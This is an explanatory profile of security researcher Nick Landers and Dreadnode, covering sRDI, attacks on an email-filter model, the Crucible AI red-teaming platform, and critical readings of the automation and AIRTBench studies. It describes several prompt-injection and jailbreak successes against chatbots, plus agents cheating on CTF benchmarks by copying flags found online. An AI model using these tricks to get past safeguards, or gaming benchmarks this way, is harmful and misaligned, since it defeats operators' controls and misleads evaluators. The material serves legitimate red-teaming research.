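# Nick Landers on offensive security and AI-powered hacking tools

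## From red-team tools to attacking machine learning, up to the founding of Dreadnode

Nick Landers is an offensive security researcher and the co-founder and chief technology officer of Dreadnode, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems and for using AI to attack other computer systems. Before that, he broke into corporate networks for clients, wrote software for that work, and taught others to write it. He has done much of his machine learning work with Will Pearce, Dreadnode's other co-founder and its chief executive.

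Both sides of that work bear on AI risk, because organisations are putting AI models where attackers can reach them, and models are becoming able to carry out attacks themselves. On 2 December, Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that two OpenAI models had, without human help, compromised a hardened simulation of a company network run by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had not planted an attack path in the network for the models to find.

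Offensive security means attacking systems with permission in order to find and show their weaknesses. A red team does this by imitating a real attacker. Practitioners often train on capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises, in which a player proves success by obtaining a hidden string, the flag. AI red teaming means attacking AI systems to find weaknesses, and the attacker may be a person, a script or another AI model. One weakness peculiar to language models is prompt injection, in which input makes a model disregard its operator's instructions. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a code interpreter. The harness is the software around the model that gives it those tools, passes results back and limits its steps.

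Prompt injection does more damage when the model has tools. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps public catalogues of attack techniques, records an early case from January 2023. MathGPT, a web application, used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn users' maths questions into Python code, and then ran the code. A researcher, Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp, typed instructions instead of a question and obtained the secret key to the application's GPT-3 account. After he reported the problem, the developers replaced the key and began to filter prompts.

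### Landers's career, and Pearce's

In 2019 Landers was technical lead at Silent Break Security, a consultancy in Lehi, Utah. According to BSidesLV's *Nick Landers*, a speaker biography from that year, he worked in consulting, red-team operations, malware development and research, and had written and presented a course series called Dark Side Ops for more than three years. The courses ran at Black Hat, a large security conference, and elsewhere. NetSPI's *Nick Landers* describes him as their founder. Pearce had also taught them for over two years by 2019.

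According to SANS, a security training organisation, Landers led the red team at Silent Break and then became vice-president of research at NetSPI, a penetration-testing company in Minneapolis. InfoconDB's *Nick Landers* also lists him as head of adversarial research and development at NetSPI. Dark Side Ops was by then past its sixth year.

Pearce and Landers both worked at Silent Break, but their careers then diverged. According to NVIDIA's *Will Pearce*, Pearce was a senior consultant at Silent Break, then led the red team for Microsoft's Azure Trustworthy ML group before joining NVIDIA's AI red team. SANS's *Will Pearce* says he led the NVIDIA team too. Decibel's *Dreadnode*, an interview with the two founders by a venture-capital firm that invested in them, introduces both as people who "built and augmented the AI red teams at Microsoft, NVIDIA" and other large companies. OODA Loop, a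 technology and security news site, repeats the line as part of Landers's background, but none of his biographies from SANS, NetSPI, BSidesLV or InfoconDB lists a job at Microsoft or NVIDIA. "Augmented" may refer to contract work, but Pearce held the leadership posts.

The interview also needs care as a source. Its answers mostly use "we", and the "I" is Pearce, who grew up in rural Kentucky, while Landers comes from a small town in Utah. Its opinions are best read as the founders' shared position in Pearce's words.

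### sRDI

Landers's best-known tool from the Silent Break years is sRDI, short for shellcode reflective DLL injection. It turns a Windows library into code that can load itself in memory, and it has nothing to do with AI.

A Windows library, or DLL, is a file of functions that programs can share. Windows normally loads it from disk into memory and connects it to the other libraries it needs. Shellcode is a compact block of machine instructions that can run from wherever it is placed in memory, without the operating system's loader. Attackers like libraries because they can write them in an ordinary programming language. Shellcode appeals to them because it can run without ever being saved as a file, and antivirus products had become good at examining files.

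Other people had already developed most of the technique behind sRDI. In 2009 Stephen Fewer released reflective DLL injection, in which a library carries its own loader and so doesn't have to be loaded from disk. In 2015 Dan Staples extended the method so that an operator could also pass data to a chosen function in the library. But operators still had to build the library specifically for the technique, which required its source code, and the loading code was bulky enough for defenders to recognise. sRDI puts the loader in a separate block of shellcode and joins it to the library, so an operator can convert a library that wasn't designed for the technique.

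NetSPI's *sRDI*, the first post about the tool, dates the release to Black Hat USA 2017, during the first run of the course Dark Side Ops II. By then, Silent Break had used the tool internally for almost two years. The code repository is under the account name "monoxgas" and acknowledges Fewer, Staples and Matt Graeber, whose method for compiling ordinary C code into shellcode it borrows. Jean-Maes credits the project to Landers in *Using SCYTHE payload as Shellcode*. In spring 2025, the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms counted 2,254 users who had bookmarked the repository and 473 copies made for further development.

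It helped red teams by keeping the visible part of an intrusion tool small. It also brought their methods closer to those of the attackers they were supposed to imitate, since the more capable hacking groups had already moved beyond the public techniques. The 2017 post mentions that antivirus vendors were promising new analytics against code injected into memory, and predicts that serious attackers already had alternatives.

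MITRE's *Reflective Code Loading* has since added this family of techniques to ATT&CK, the catalogue that many security teams use to plan detection. The entry names hostile users, including the North Korean groups Lazarus and Kimsuky. It also lists Lizar, malware that took a reflective-injection module from GitHub. That module is not identified as sRDI, but the case illustrates the usual objection to publishing such tools, which is that criminals can download them too. The usual reply is that defenders cannot test against methods only criminals have. Landers later faced the same trade-off with AI.

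### The Power Platform finding

At NetSPI, Landers also did more conventional vulnerability research. The clearest example involves a flaw in Microsoft's Power Platform, a set of cloud services for automating office tasks. NetSPI credits him by name with the discovery, though its technical account uses "we".

Customers can install a gateway inside their own network so that the cloud automations can reach local files and databases. The cloud and the gateway exchange messages by converting program objects to text on one side and rebuilding them on the other. The rebuilding step, called deserialization, is dangerous when the sender can choose which kinds of object the receiver builds, because building certain kinds runs code. Microsoft had a filter to prevent this, but it allowed anything from several families of Microsoft's own libraries, which let a dangerous object through.

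NetSPI first looked at how an attacker in the cloud could reach into a customer's network, but attacking the cloud from the customer's side proved more productive. A counterfeit gateway could answer Microsoft's cloud with a malicious message, and the cloud would rebuild the object in the message and run the attacker's code. NetSPI gained full control of a machine inside Microsoft's service and calculated that this gave access to at least 1,300 secrets and certificates in about 180 digital vaults. Some of that access crossed the boundaries between tenants, the separate compartments in which Microsoft keeps its customers. The team then gave up the machines and reported its findings to Microsoft in September 2022. Microsoft deployed a fix to the public cloud in November and to the remaining regions in December, using a stricter filter with separate versions for the cloud and the gateway.

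Landers concluded that security teams should "assume most connected systems and apps are exploitable". The flaw illustrates why. Microsoft had considered hostile messages and built a check, but the check was based on where code came from, not on what it could do.

### Proof Pudding

By then Landers had attacked a machine-learning system. On 7 September 2019 he and Pearce gave a 45-minute talk at DerbyCon, a hacker conference. In the abstract, *42*, Landers and Pearce (2019) observed that defenders expected machine learning to solve all their problems, while research on what it could do for a red team was hard to find. Two days later the code for Proof Pudding, their attack on a commercial email filter, appeared under Pearce's account. The repository's introduction, *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019), names them as joint authors and gives the aim as stealing scored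 data from Proofpoint's filter and using it to build a "copy-cat model".

Proofpoint sells a product that scores incoming email and holds back messages that look suspicious. The product wrote its model's scores into the email headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide from readers. An attacker could collect many messages with their scores and use them as a labelled training set.

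MITRE describes the attack in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The researchers sent many emails through the filter and collected the scores. They chose to imitate one of several scores, "mlxlogscore", because it correlated with the filter's other ratings for spam and phishing. It generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher values meaning a safer message. They trained a small neural network on the emails and their mlxlogscore values, using only which words each message contained, not their order.

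Such a copy only has to rank messages in roughly the same order as the original, even if it works differently inside. Its owners can then query it as often as they like on their own computer, where the vendor can't see them. The copy showed which words moved the score. The good words included "calculation", "asset" and "tyson", and the bad ones included "software", "99" and "unsub". A penalty for "unsub" makes sense, since bulk mail is full of unsubscribe links. "Tyson" looks more like an accident of the training data, which is useful to an attacker because no human reader would suspect the word. According to MITRE, the researchers used these findings to write malicious emails that the real system scored favourably.

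MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the entry for the flaw in the public register of software vulnerabilities, appeared on 30 March 2020 and covers Proofpoint Email Protection up to 8 September 2019. It rates the severity as "low", 3.7 out of 10, based on a minor loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity. That rating is fair for a leak of a few numbers, but it reflects less well that an attacker can use them to predict how the filter will score an email before sending it.

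In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint disputed the practical importance of the finding. The company accepted that all versions of Email Protection were affected, but said that the copied score came from an engine used only for spam, not malware, and was an interim value that did not itself decide what to block. Most customers also ran a newer engine that updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, so a copy built from a batch of old scores would not match it, and spam rules changed every five minutes. Proofpoint recommended a setting that stops mail to non-existent addresses from bouncing back with the scores attached, and told customers they could remove the scores from headers without weakening the filtering.

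These points limit the result but do not refute it. Customers who relied on the older engine alone were exposed, and Proofpoint did not deny that outsiders could model the score. MITRE describes emails "going undetected by the system" but gives no success rate, comparison with ordinary emails or count of customers on whom the attack would have worked. In the interview with Decibel, the founders said, "It lacked any of the normal academic rigor, but it worked," which is about right.

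They also call it one of the first tangible examples of an attack on machine learning defeating a widely used defensive product. "One of" is accurate, because Skylight Cyber had published a way to bypass Cylance's AI malware detector in July 2019, two months before the talk. Proof Pudding used a different method, in which the attackers worked out their inputs on a substitute model and then used them against the target. Researchers at Berkeley used the same method in 2020, when they copied commercial translation services and used the copies to find inputs that made the real ones fail. In 2021 a team at Kaspersky did much the same to one of its own malware detectors.

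### Machine learning as a red-team tool, and Dreadnode

Proof Pudding used machine learning against a defender's model. Over the same period, Landers and Pearce were also trying to use machine learning in their own operations, starting with the logs of past intrusions. The interview mentions three experiments: predicting the next command an operator would type, recognising sandboxes, and using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to find paths through a network.

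The sandbox work is the one that Pearce and Landers wrote up as a formal paper, *Machine Learning for Offensive Security* (2020), with Nancy Fulda of Brigham Young University. A sandbox is an isolated machine on which a security product opens a suspicious attachment to see what it does. A red team wants to detect that it has landed in one and stop before revealing anything about its tools. Pearce, Landers and Fulda tried to detect sandboxes from the list of programs running on the machine. An employee's computer has office software, a browser and perhaps a music player open, while a sandbox starts up, runs one file and closes. In their data, real machines had an average of 89 running programs and sandboxes had 31.

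They gathered 384 such lists through phishing emails and labelled them by hand, 324 as real machines and 60 as sandboxes. They gave each model three numbers per machine: the count of programs, the count of user accounts running them, and the ratio of the two. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, classified 94.8% of the test cases correctly, and a small neural network 92.7%. The team preferred the tree because they could see why it made each decision.

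The headline figure makes the decision tree look better than it was, because the test set held 67 real machines and only 10 sandboxes. A program that answered "real" every time would have scored 87%. The tree caught seven of the ten sandboxes and took the other three for real machines, which Pearce and colleagues acknowledge is the worse mistake for an attacker. Because a person had supplied the labels, the models were also learning to reproduce an analyst's judgement rather than independently verified facts. Pearce and colleagues also acknowledge that the data set was small and uncleaned, that vendors could change all their sandboxes overnight, and that an analyst on the defending side could feed the system false lists.

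The founders later told Decibel that these projects were "all cool" but lacked a "so what" moment. Each model did one small job, on scarce data, with inputs that an expert had picked by hand. They say their expectations changed with the arrival of GPT-1 and GPT-2, OpenAI's first two large text-generating models, after which the direction of AI in offensive security seemed obvious to them. They do not explain why in detail. The reason is probably that so much of an intruder's work consists of text (commands, their output, source code, emails to a target), and this single kind of model learned from text in general and did not need a new hand-built data set for each task.

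The interview probably simplifies the change of mind, which was perhaps more gradual. Researchers at Brown University had replicated GPT-2 by August 2019, before the DerbyCon talk and well before the sandbox paper. For future work, that paper proposes using language techniques to classify documents, not to generate commands. The change also had a second cause. The founders say NVIDIA told them to take on the hardest problem they could think of, with seemingly unlimited computing power. Given where each of them worked, that experience was presumably Pearce's originally.

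The two men then founded Dreadnode because they believed that if they did not develop AI's offensive uses, someone with worse intentions would. SecurityWeek's *Offensive AI Startup Dreadnode Secures $14M to Stress-Test AI Systems* describes Pearce as the former head of NVIDIA's AI red team and Landers as the former vice-president of research at NetSPI. Dreadnode raised the $14 million in a Series A round, usually a young company's first large one, from investors including Decibel, Next Frontier Capital, Sands Capital, Indie VC and In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of the US intelligence agencies. The company already had Crucible, a hosted platform of CTF challenges in which the target is an AI or machine-learning system. It said it would use the money to develop and sell two new products, one for training and testing hacking agents and one for attacking AI systems already in use.

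## Crucible and what its records show about human and automated attacks

Crucible was Dreadnode's first platform. Anyone with a free account could try its challenges, and the company recorded every attempt. Landers and six colleagues later used those records to compare people who attacked language models by hand with people who automated their attacks.

### How a challenge works

Each challenge is a small web application that contains an AI system and runs separately from the other challenges. Players can message the AI system in a chat window or write software that does so through a programming interface, for which Dreadnode supplies sample Python code. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, explain that Crucible logs the time, input and output of each attempt made by either method. A successful attack yields a flag with a cryptographic signature,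 so players cannot forge one.

Brian Fehrman, a researcher at Black Hills Information Security, used the programming interface to attack "Bear 4", a challenge in which a chatbot hides the name of a bear. In *Pitting AI Against AI*, he used PyRIT, Microsoft's free software for AI red teaming. PyRIT had an OpenAI model write a message to the chatbot, read the reply and try again until a reply contained the flag. This took seven messages, and his experiments cost about 25 cents.

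Dreadnode sorts its challenges into five types:

- **Analysis:** find a flag hidden in data. These are the easiest on average.
- **Evasion:** get an input past a threshold, such as a classifier's cut-off score.
- **Exploitation:** make the system run code that it should not run.
- **Extraction:** build a working copy of a model, or recover its hidden instructions.
- **Inversion:** reconstruct the data on which a model was trained.

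Extraction and inversion are the hardest on average. Landers and Pearce had done an extraction in 2019, when they copied Proofpoint's email filter. The targets include chatbots, and Dreadnode's *Welcome to Crucible* also lists attacks on systems that classify images or recognise speech.

Crucible hosted official competitions at Black Hat and for GovTech Singapore, the Singapore government's technology agency, in 2024. The effect shows in the data Mulla and colleagues analysed, which included more users from Singapore (598) than from the United States (559). The founders told Decibel that Crucible had drawn thousands of participants and collected about 10 million data points, but did not define a data point.

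### The 2024 DEF CON exercise

In August 2024, Crucible was the main way into Generative Red Team 2, a two-day contest at the hacker convention DEF CON in Las Vegas. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, paired with WildGuard, a model meant to screen out harmful requests and answers. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants produced 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

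The organisers required participants to show that OLMo systematically fell short of its model card, the document describing what it was supposed to do. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, were not enough on their own, because any language model will sometimes give a bad answer. According to a participant's account for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, one claim in the card was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. To challenge that claim, participants needed enough samples to show a lower rate.

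Many hackers found this frustrating, and the judges sent most reports back at the first stage of review. The judges then introduced two rewards, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. People began to mass-produce jailbreaks for the $50 reward, so the judges stopped paying it for jailbreaks at the end of the first day. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges refused his single prompts, and again when they stopped the $50 payments for jailbreaks. After several talks with them, he learned to build a case for a systematic failure, and he left with $2,350.

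CSET's participant won the prize for the best single submission. He started with a jailbreak that switched between languages, but then noticed that the model card did not rule out legal advice. He asked OLMo to summarise laws that did not exist, and it made up their contents. The judges asked for 20 different prompts showing the problem, then added a warning about professional advice to the card.

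The contest also exposed a fault in how the organisers had connected the two models. When WildGuard flagged a request, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of inserting a refusal itself, so OLMo could still comply. McGregor and colleagues discovered while processing reports that this made jailbreaks easier than they had expected. Participants had not known about the fault.

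The organisers had planned Crucible's chat window as a warm-up. They expected people to move on to Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Safety Institute, and submit results through a programming interface. Most of the reports they accepted came through the chat window anyway, because it was much less work. CSET's prizewinner thought Inspect's automation was a huge boost to anyone who "braved learning how to use it", which suggests that few people automate partly because the tools are hard to learn.

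### Landers's part, and Crucible in 2026

It is unclear how much of Crucible is Landers's own work. Dreadnode's documentation credits the challenges to its team without naming him, and McGregor and colleagues likewise thank "the Dreadnode team" for keeping the servers running through the contest. His documented contributions are co-founding Dreadnode and co-writing the study of Crucible's records with lead author Rob Mulla and five others.

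The platform's present status is also unclear. Dreadnode (2025) added a challenge called Voyager in April of that year, and in May made some challenges harder "to align with model improvements". On 21 November it fixed a fault that could trap people in endless redirects when opening Crucible. The summaries in Dreadnode's *Release Notes* (2026), which run from May to October, neither mention Crucible nor announce its closure. The company has shifted its focus to products such as the agent in Dreadnode's *AI Red Teaming*, which chooses and runs attacks on a customer's AI system after the customer describes the goal in plain language.

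### The study of automation

The study covers 30 Crucible challenges that used language models, over the 400 days from 16 February 2024 to 21 March 2025. In that time, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts. Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but users kept trying and eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they took on. The median user made 18 attempts, while the most active made 37,698. A quarter of all attempts went into one challenge, "brig1", in which players had to trick an agent into running system commands.

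Crucible had not recorded who was using automation, so Mulla and colleagues had to infer it. They divided each user's activity on a challenge into sessions, starting a new one whenever the user paused for more than five minutes. Then they sorted the sessions in stages:

1. Simple rules dealt with the clearest cases. A session counted as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests in total or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it had 10 or fewer. The researchers also labelled 159 sessions themselves.
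2. They trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to the less obvious sessions. It relied most on the number of requests, the variety of internet addresses and the regularity of the timing.
3. Two language models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, read the sessions that the classifier had marked as likely to be automated, including the messages themselves. The verdict of either model was enough to count a session as automated.

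This method classified 868 of 19,823 sessions as automated. GPT-4o alone had flagged more, 881, so the team must have applied a further step that they do not describe. They acknowledge that their method probably mistakes some manual sessions for automated ones.

For their main comparison, Mulla and colleagues used user-challenge pairs, each covering all of one user's work on one challenge. They counted a pair as automated if it included at least one automated session, even if the user had also worked by hand. The solve counts in this table are calculated from their percentages.

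| Approach | User-challenge pairs | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual only | 6,280 | 2,992 | 47.6% |
| Any automation | 347 | 241 | 69.5% |
| – Automated only | 160 | 123 | 76.9% |
| – Mixed | 187 | 118 | 63.1% |

The paper's 5.2% figure is the share of user-challenge pairs that were automated, although the abstract calls it the share of users who automated and the introduction calls it the share of attacks. The user counts for the 30 challenges add up to 6,627 pairs, of which 347 were automated. The paper doesn't report how many people automated. It would be 21% of users if each of the 347 pairs belonged to a different person, and far lower if a few enthusiasts accounted for all of them.

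Two of the solves illustrate the methods. In "popcorn", a chatbot has access to a database and must not reveal one of its tables. An automated session tried 614 variations on database queries and polite requests. The last one misspelled the name of the protected table and assured the chatbot that the request was safe. The chatbot said it was refusing but printed the table anyway. In "whatistheflag", a chatbot has the flag in its instructions and must keep it secret. A person working manually got it in 12 attempts by presenting the secret as the answer in a guessing game.

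Mulla and colleagues take these as typical of each method's strengths, with automation searching thoroughly and people making creative leaps. But the winning message in the automated session was fairly creative too, and a script could plausibly come up with a guessing game. The targets were also weak for their time. Most of the challenges whose models the paper lists ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Mixtral 8x7B, both released in 2023.

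### How much of the gap is due to automation

A difference of about 22 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. With 347 cases, sampling error would be around five points either way if the cases were independent. They aren't quite, because one person can account for several, but this probably doesn't affect the conclusion much.

Mulla and colleagues concede that difficulty may distort the comparison. People have more reason to write a script when they are stuck than when they can solve a puzzle in two minutes. By itself, that should make automation look worse, since it would face the harder challenges. But difficulty makes little difference overall. Weighting each challenge's manual success rate by how often people automated that challenge gives roughly 48%, almost the same as the actual manual rate. For single challenges, the numbers are often too small to use. For example, "fragile"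 and "miner" had one automated solve each.

The bigger problem is that users chose whether to automate. Someone who writes a program to attack a chatbot can code, probably knows more about language models than the average visitor, and takes the challenge seriously. Many of the users who didn't automate may have been trying a few messages at a conference. They would have done worse even if everyone had worked by hand.

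The labels also partly reflect persistence. The number of requests was the strongest clue the classifier used, and a user who sent three messages and left counted as a manual failure. A run like Fehrman's, which was automated from start to finish but only seven messages long, would have been wrongly counted as manual.

Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. These appear to be averages per user-challenge pair, since 347 automated pairs and 6,280 manual pairs would then give about 214,200 attempts, almost exactly the size of the data set. They cannot be averages per session, because the 868 automated sessions alone would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the whole data set. If that reading is right, automated pairs produced around three-quarters of all attempts and needed about 680 attempts per solve, against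 17 for manual pairs. Automation seems to have succeeded more often by making many more attempts, each with little effort. This is an advantage for attackers and supports the paper's recommendation that defenders limit request rates, but it is not evidence that automated attacks were better designed.

The paper's main practical advice is that people should find promising ideas and then use automation to explore them. The success rates do not support this advice, since mixed approaches had a success rate 14 points lower than pure automation. They do not refute it either, because many people may have turned to a script only after failing by hand, or gone back to typing after their script failed.

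The claims about speed are weaker still. The study measures solve time as calendar time from a user's first message on a challenge to the successful one, including breaks. If someone tries for five minutes, goes to bed and succeeds the next morning, the solve time includes the whole night. The only automated solve of brig1 took 7,512.7 hours, or 313 days, and presumably no script ran for that long. Medians are less sensitive to such cases. Mulla and colleagues report medians of 1.5 minutes for manual solves and 11.6 minutes for automated ones, which makes manual solves 7.7 times faster, not 5.2 times as they state. Rounding cannot account for the difference. They also report a median of 22 minutes for users who solved challenges, which must measure something else, because the median of a combined group has to lie between the medians of its parts. They give a manual solve time for popcorn,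 although their per-challenge figures show no manual solves of it.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) repeats the 69.5% and 47.6% figures without caveats, as a reason to hand red teaming to AI agents. The study behind those figures did not separate agents from ordinary scripts, so it offers little support for doing that, though there may be other good reasons to.

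A randomised comparison would settle much of this. Researchers could randomly assign each volunteer some challenges to attack by hand and others to attack with automation, so that skill and enthusiasm would be equal on both sides. They would know which method each person was using without guessing from the logs. They could also set the same time limit for everyone, count the time spent writing scripts, and assign some people to begin by hand and then automate, which would directly test the advice about mixed approaches. As an easier first step, they could check whether people in Crucible's existing records did better on the challenges they automated than on the ones they attacked by hand.

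Such an experiment would now need to include agents that work alone. OtterSec, a security company that sponsors these contests, complains in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (2026) that AI solves most standard CTF challenges on the first try. At DEF CON in 2026, the entrants in AI Village's *HalCTF* were agents that had to find the flags by themselves. Dreadnode had already begun to measure this ability in 2025 with AIRTBench, which tested language models on Crucible's challenges.

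## AIRTBench and how well models attacked AI systems on their own

In *AIRTBench* (June 2025), Dawson, Mulla, Landers and Shane Caldwell, all of Dreadnode, tested whether 12 language models could solve 70 of Crucible's challenges without human help. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43. The scores reflect what models could do in spring 2025.

### What happens in a run

A human player on Crucible starts from a notebook that contains the goal and Dreadnode's sample Python code. The AIRTBench harness gives the model the same notebook as plain text, along with a key to the platform. The model replies with Python code between a pair of tags. According to Dreadnode's guide to the agent, the harness runs this code in an isolated container with machine-learning and security libraries, then returns the output, including any error messages. The model reads the output and writes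 more code.

When the model finds something that looks like a flag, it submits it and Crucible checks it. The run continues until the model submits a correct flag or reaches 100 steps, and the model has no option to give up. The models submitted 73,182 wrong flags, about nine per run, and Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted 803 in a single run. Some were filler, such as a made-up flag containing "iamdone". Dawson and colleagues see signs of overthinking and apparent frustration in these. A simpler explanation is that the harness kept prompting the model for another step when it had nothing left to try.

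Each model except GPT-4.5 had ten runs at each challenge, or 700 in total. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI withdrew partway through the study, had 366 runs, between three and seven per challenge.

### Two success rates

The suite success rate is the share of challenges that a model solved at least once. The overall success rate is the share of all its runs that ended with the correct flag. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43 challenges, a suite success rate of 61.4%, but only 328 of its 700 runs succeeded, an overall success rate of 46.9%. The suite rate is more relevant to an attacker who can easily retry, while the overall rate is more relevant to a company that plans to run an agent once against its own product.

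| Model | Challenges solved | Suite success rate | Overall success rate | Runs with a formatting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 | 61.4% | 46.9% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 | 55.7% | 34.3% | 30.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 34 | 48.6% | 36.9% | 3.0% |
| o3-mini | 33 | 47.1% | 28.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 42.9% | 26.4% | 53.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 29 | 41.4% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
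| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 38.6% | 16.9% | 75.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 34.3% | 20.3% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22 | 31.4% | 15.1% | 80.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 10.0% | 1.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen QwQ 32B | 2 | 2.9% | 0.6% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved five more challenges than GPT-4.5 but succeeded in a smaller share of its runs. GPT-4.5 had about half as many tries at each challenge, so its suite rate, the share of challenges solved at least once, is probably too low. Llama 4 Scout solved seven challenges, each in exactly one run out of ten, so its suite rate was 10% but it succeeded in only 1% of its runs.

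Dawson and colleagues conclude that frontier models are "far outpacing open-source alternatives", and name Llama 4 Scout as the best "truly open-source" model. This depends on leaving out DeepSeek R1, whose weights anyone can download and which the paper's own list of models classes as open. R1 solved 29 challenges, more than GPT-4o. It did far better than the Llama models, and the gap between it and most of the closed models was much smaller. The paper's cost analysis lists 137 successful runs for R1, not the 188 behind its 26.9% success rate, and does not explain the difference.

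Together, the 12 models solved 46 challenges. Claude solved 43 of these, and the other 11 models added only three more. No model solved the remaining 24.

### Where the models did well

Dreadnode rates 37 of the challenges as easy, 23 as medium and 10 as hard. Across all the models, 31.7% of runs succeeded on easy challenges, 10.7% on medium ones and 1.8% on hard ones. The weakest models lower these averages. Claude's rates were 65.1%, 31.7% and 14.0%.

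Even Claude's 14% on hard challenges comes from only three of the ten. Nine of its 14 successes were on "pickle", which involves malicious data files, four on a data-analysis puzzle and one on "turtle", described below. No model solved any of the other seven hard challenges. Four of the easy challenges also went unsolved, so Dreadnode's ratings are only a rough guide to what is hard for a model.

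Success rates also varied by type of attack. The paper reports averages across all models of 49% for prompt injection, 11% for model inversion and 7% for system exploitation, but these figures match the averages for only the six best models. Across all 12 models, the rates are about 31%, 5% and 5%.

Prompt injection probably suits language models because both the attack and the feedback are ordinary text. The attacking model can learn something about what to try next from a refusal in plain English, whereas an inversion challenge may return little more than a score. But inversion and system exploitation had only five challenges each, so one challenge can move the average a lot. For example, "Pickle" accounts for nine of Claude's 13 successes in system exploitation.

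The attacks on language models also include an odd exception. In three challenges that Dreadnode rates as easy, the player has to extract a target's hidden instructions. The models succeeded in two of about 345 runs, although between 22% and 31% of human players solved each challenge.

### The turtle challenge

In "turtle", the target is a language model that writes small drawing programs. The player has to get the model to write a program with a particular kind of security flaw, which its safeguards are meant to prevent. Four of the 69 people who tried succeeded (6%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout each solved it in one run out of ten.

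Claude needed 30 steps and tried at least 15 approaches. It told the target to ignore its instructions and posed as a teacher of computer security, but both attempts failed. It succeeded with a simpler request that seemed to be about repairing code. Gemini took 41 steps. It first worked out that the system was running the programs the target wrote, then refined a long, exact specification until the target followed it. Llama took six steps. It gave the target some flawed code and asked for a safer version, and the target's rewrite contained a different flaw.

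Llama solved turtle in one of ten runs, which is too little evidence for Dawson and colleagues' suggestion that it has a specialised ability hidden by its overall score. A model with a true 10% chance of success per run would fail all ten runs about a third of the time, so some of the nine models that never solved turtle may have been just as good at it. Llama succeeded in only seven of its 700 runs overall, and one of those successes happened to be on a hard challenge.

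The human rate of 6% is not directly comparable with the models' 10% either. A person could return to the challenge over several weeks, while a model started over in each run and had to stop after 100 steps.

### The 5,000-fold efficiency claim

According to the paper's abstract, models solved hard challenges more than 5,000 times as efficiently as people. That figure seems to come from the Turtle challenge. People who solved it took 1,296.5 hours on average, while successful runs took 8.9 minutes for Claude, 18.4 for Gemini and 0.3 for Llama. The paper does not show its calculation, but dividing the human average by the average of the Claude and Gemini times gives about 5,700.

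The human average of 54 days must be calendar time, including breaks, like Crucible's other solve times. The same problem affects easy challenges such as Bear 4, which has an average human time of 41.6 hours.

The agents' times cover only successful runs, so Claude's 8.9 minutes leave out the nine runs in which it failed to solve turtle. The paper's cost figures include failures, which makes them more useful here. Ten runs at turtle cost about $49 with Claude, $154 with Gemini and 82 cents with Llama, and each model solved it once. That is still cheap compared with a day of a security researcher's time.

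The ratio is much smaller on challenges that people finish in one sitting. "Pieceofcake" took people half an hour on average and Claude 0.4 minutes, a ratio of about 75. That may still be too high as a general figure, since Mulla and colleagues found a median of 1.5 minutes for manual solves across Crucible's language-model challenges. Agents were probably faster than people at the challenges they could solve, but we can't tell from the data by how much. A fair comparison would count the time people spent actively working and all the agents' runs, including the failures. Dheekonda and colleagues, including Landers, repeated the 5,000-fold figure in May 2026 without these qualifications.

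### Could the models have looked up the answers?

Almost all of the challenges were public, and some players had published their solutions, as Fehrman did for Bear 4. A published solution could have been in a model's training data, or the model could have fetched one during the test through the container's internet connection. Dawson and colleagues do not report checking for either.

This has made a large difference on other benchmarks. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, gave an existing hacking agent a web-search tool and tested it on old CTF challenges, and its success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat. In 63 of them the agent copied a flag from the internet, and in eight it used a published solution.

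AIRTBench is probably less exposed. Its agents had no search tool, though they could have written code to download a page. Crucible also generates its flags dynamically, so a flag copied from a blog post should not work, although the method described in the post might. The models' failures are also some evidence that they didn't rely heavily on published solutions, which should have helped them solve popular challenges early. No model solved "extractor2", for example, although 99 people had.

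The run logs could help settle the matter. Dreadnode has published a data set of about 8,070 entries, which fits the study's 8,066 runs. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) offer a method for examining such records, which they applied to 1,435 attempts by six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, at four sets of ordinary hacking challenges. Two language models labelled each step, and security researchers rechecked a sample. Depending on the set, 62% to 87% of the recovered flags followed a demonstrated attack. In other cases the agent found an exposed flag, remembered it, or worked it out without showing an attack. AIRTBench counts any correct flag as a success, so a similar audit might lower its scores somewhat.

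### Formatting errors

The harness could run a model's code only if the model wrote the tags around it correctly. Some models often closed a tag with the wrong name or stopped before closing it. These errors appeared in 697 of Qwen's 700 runs (99.6%), compared with 2.9% of o3-mini's. Qwen's score is therefore a very poor measure of its ability to hack AI systems.

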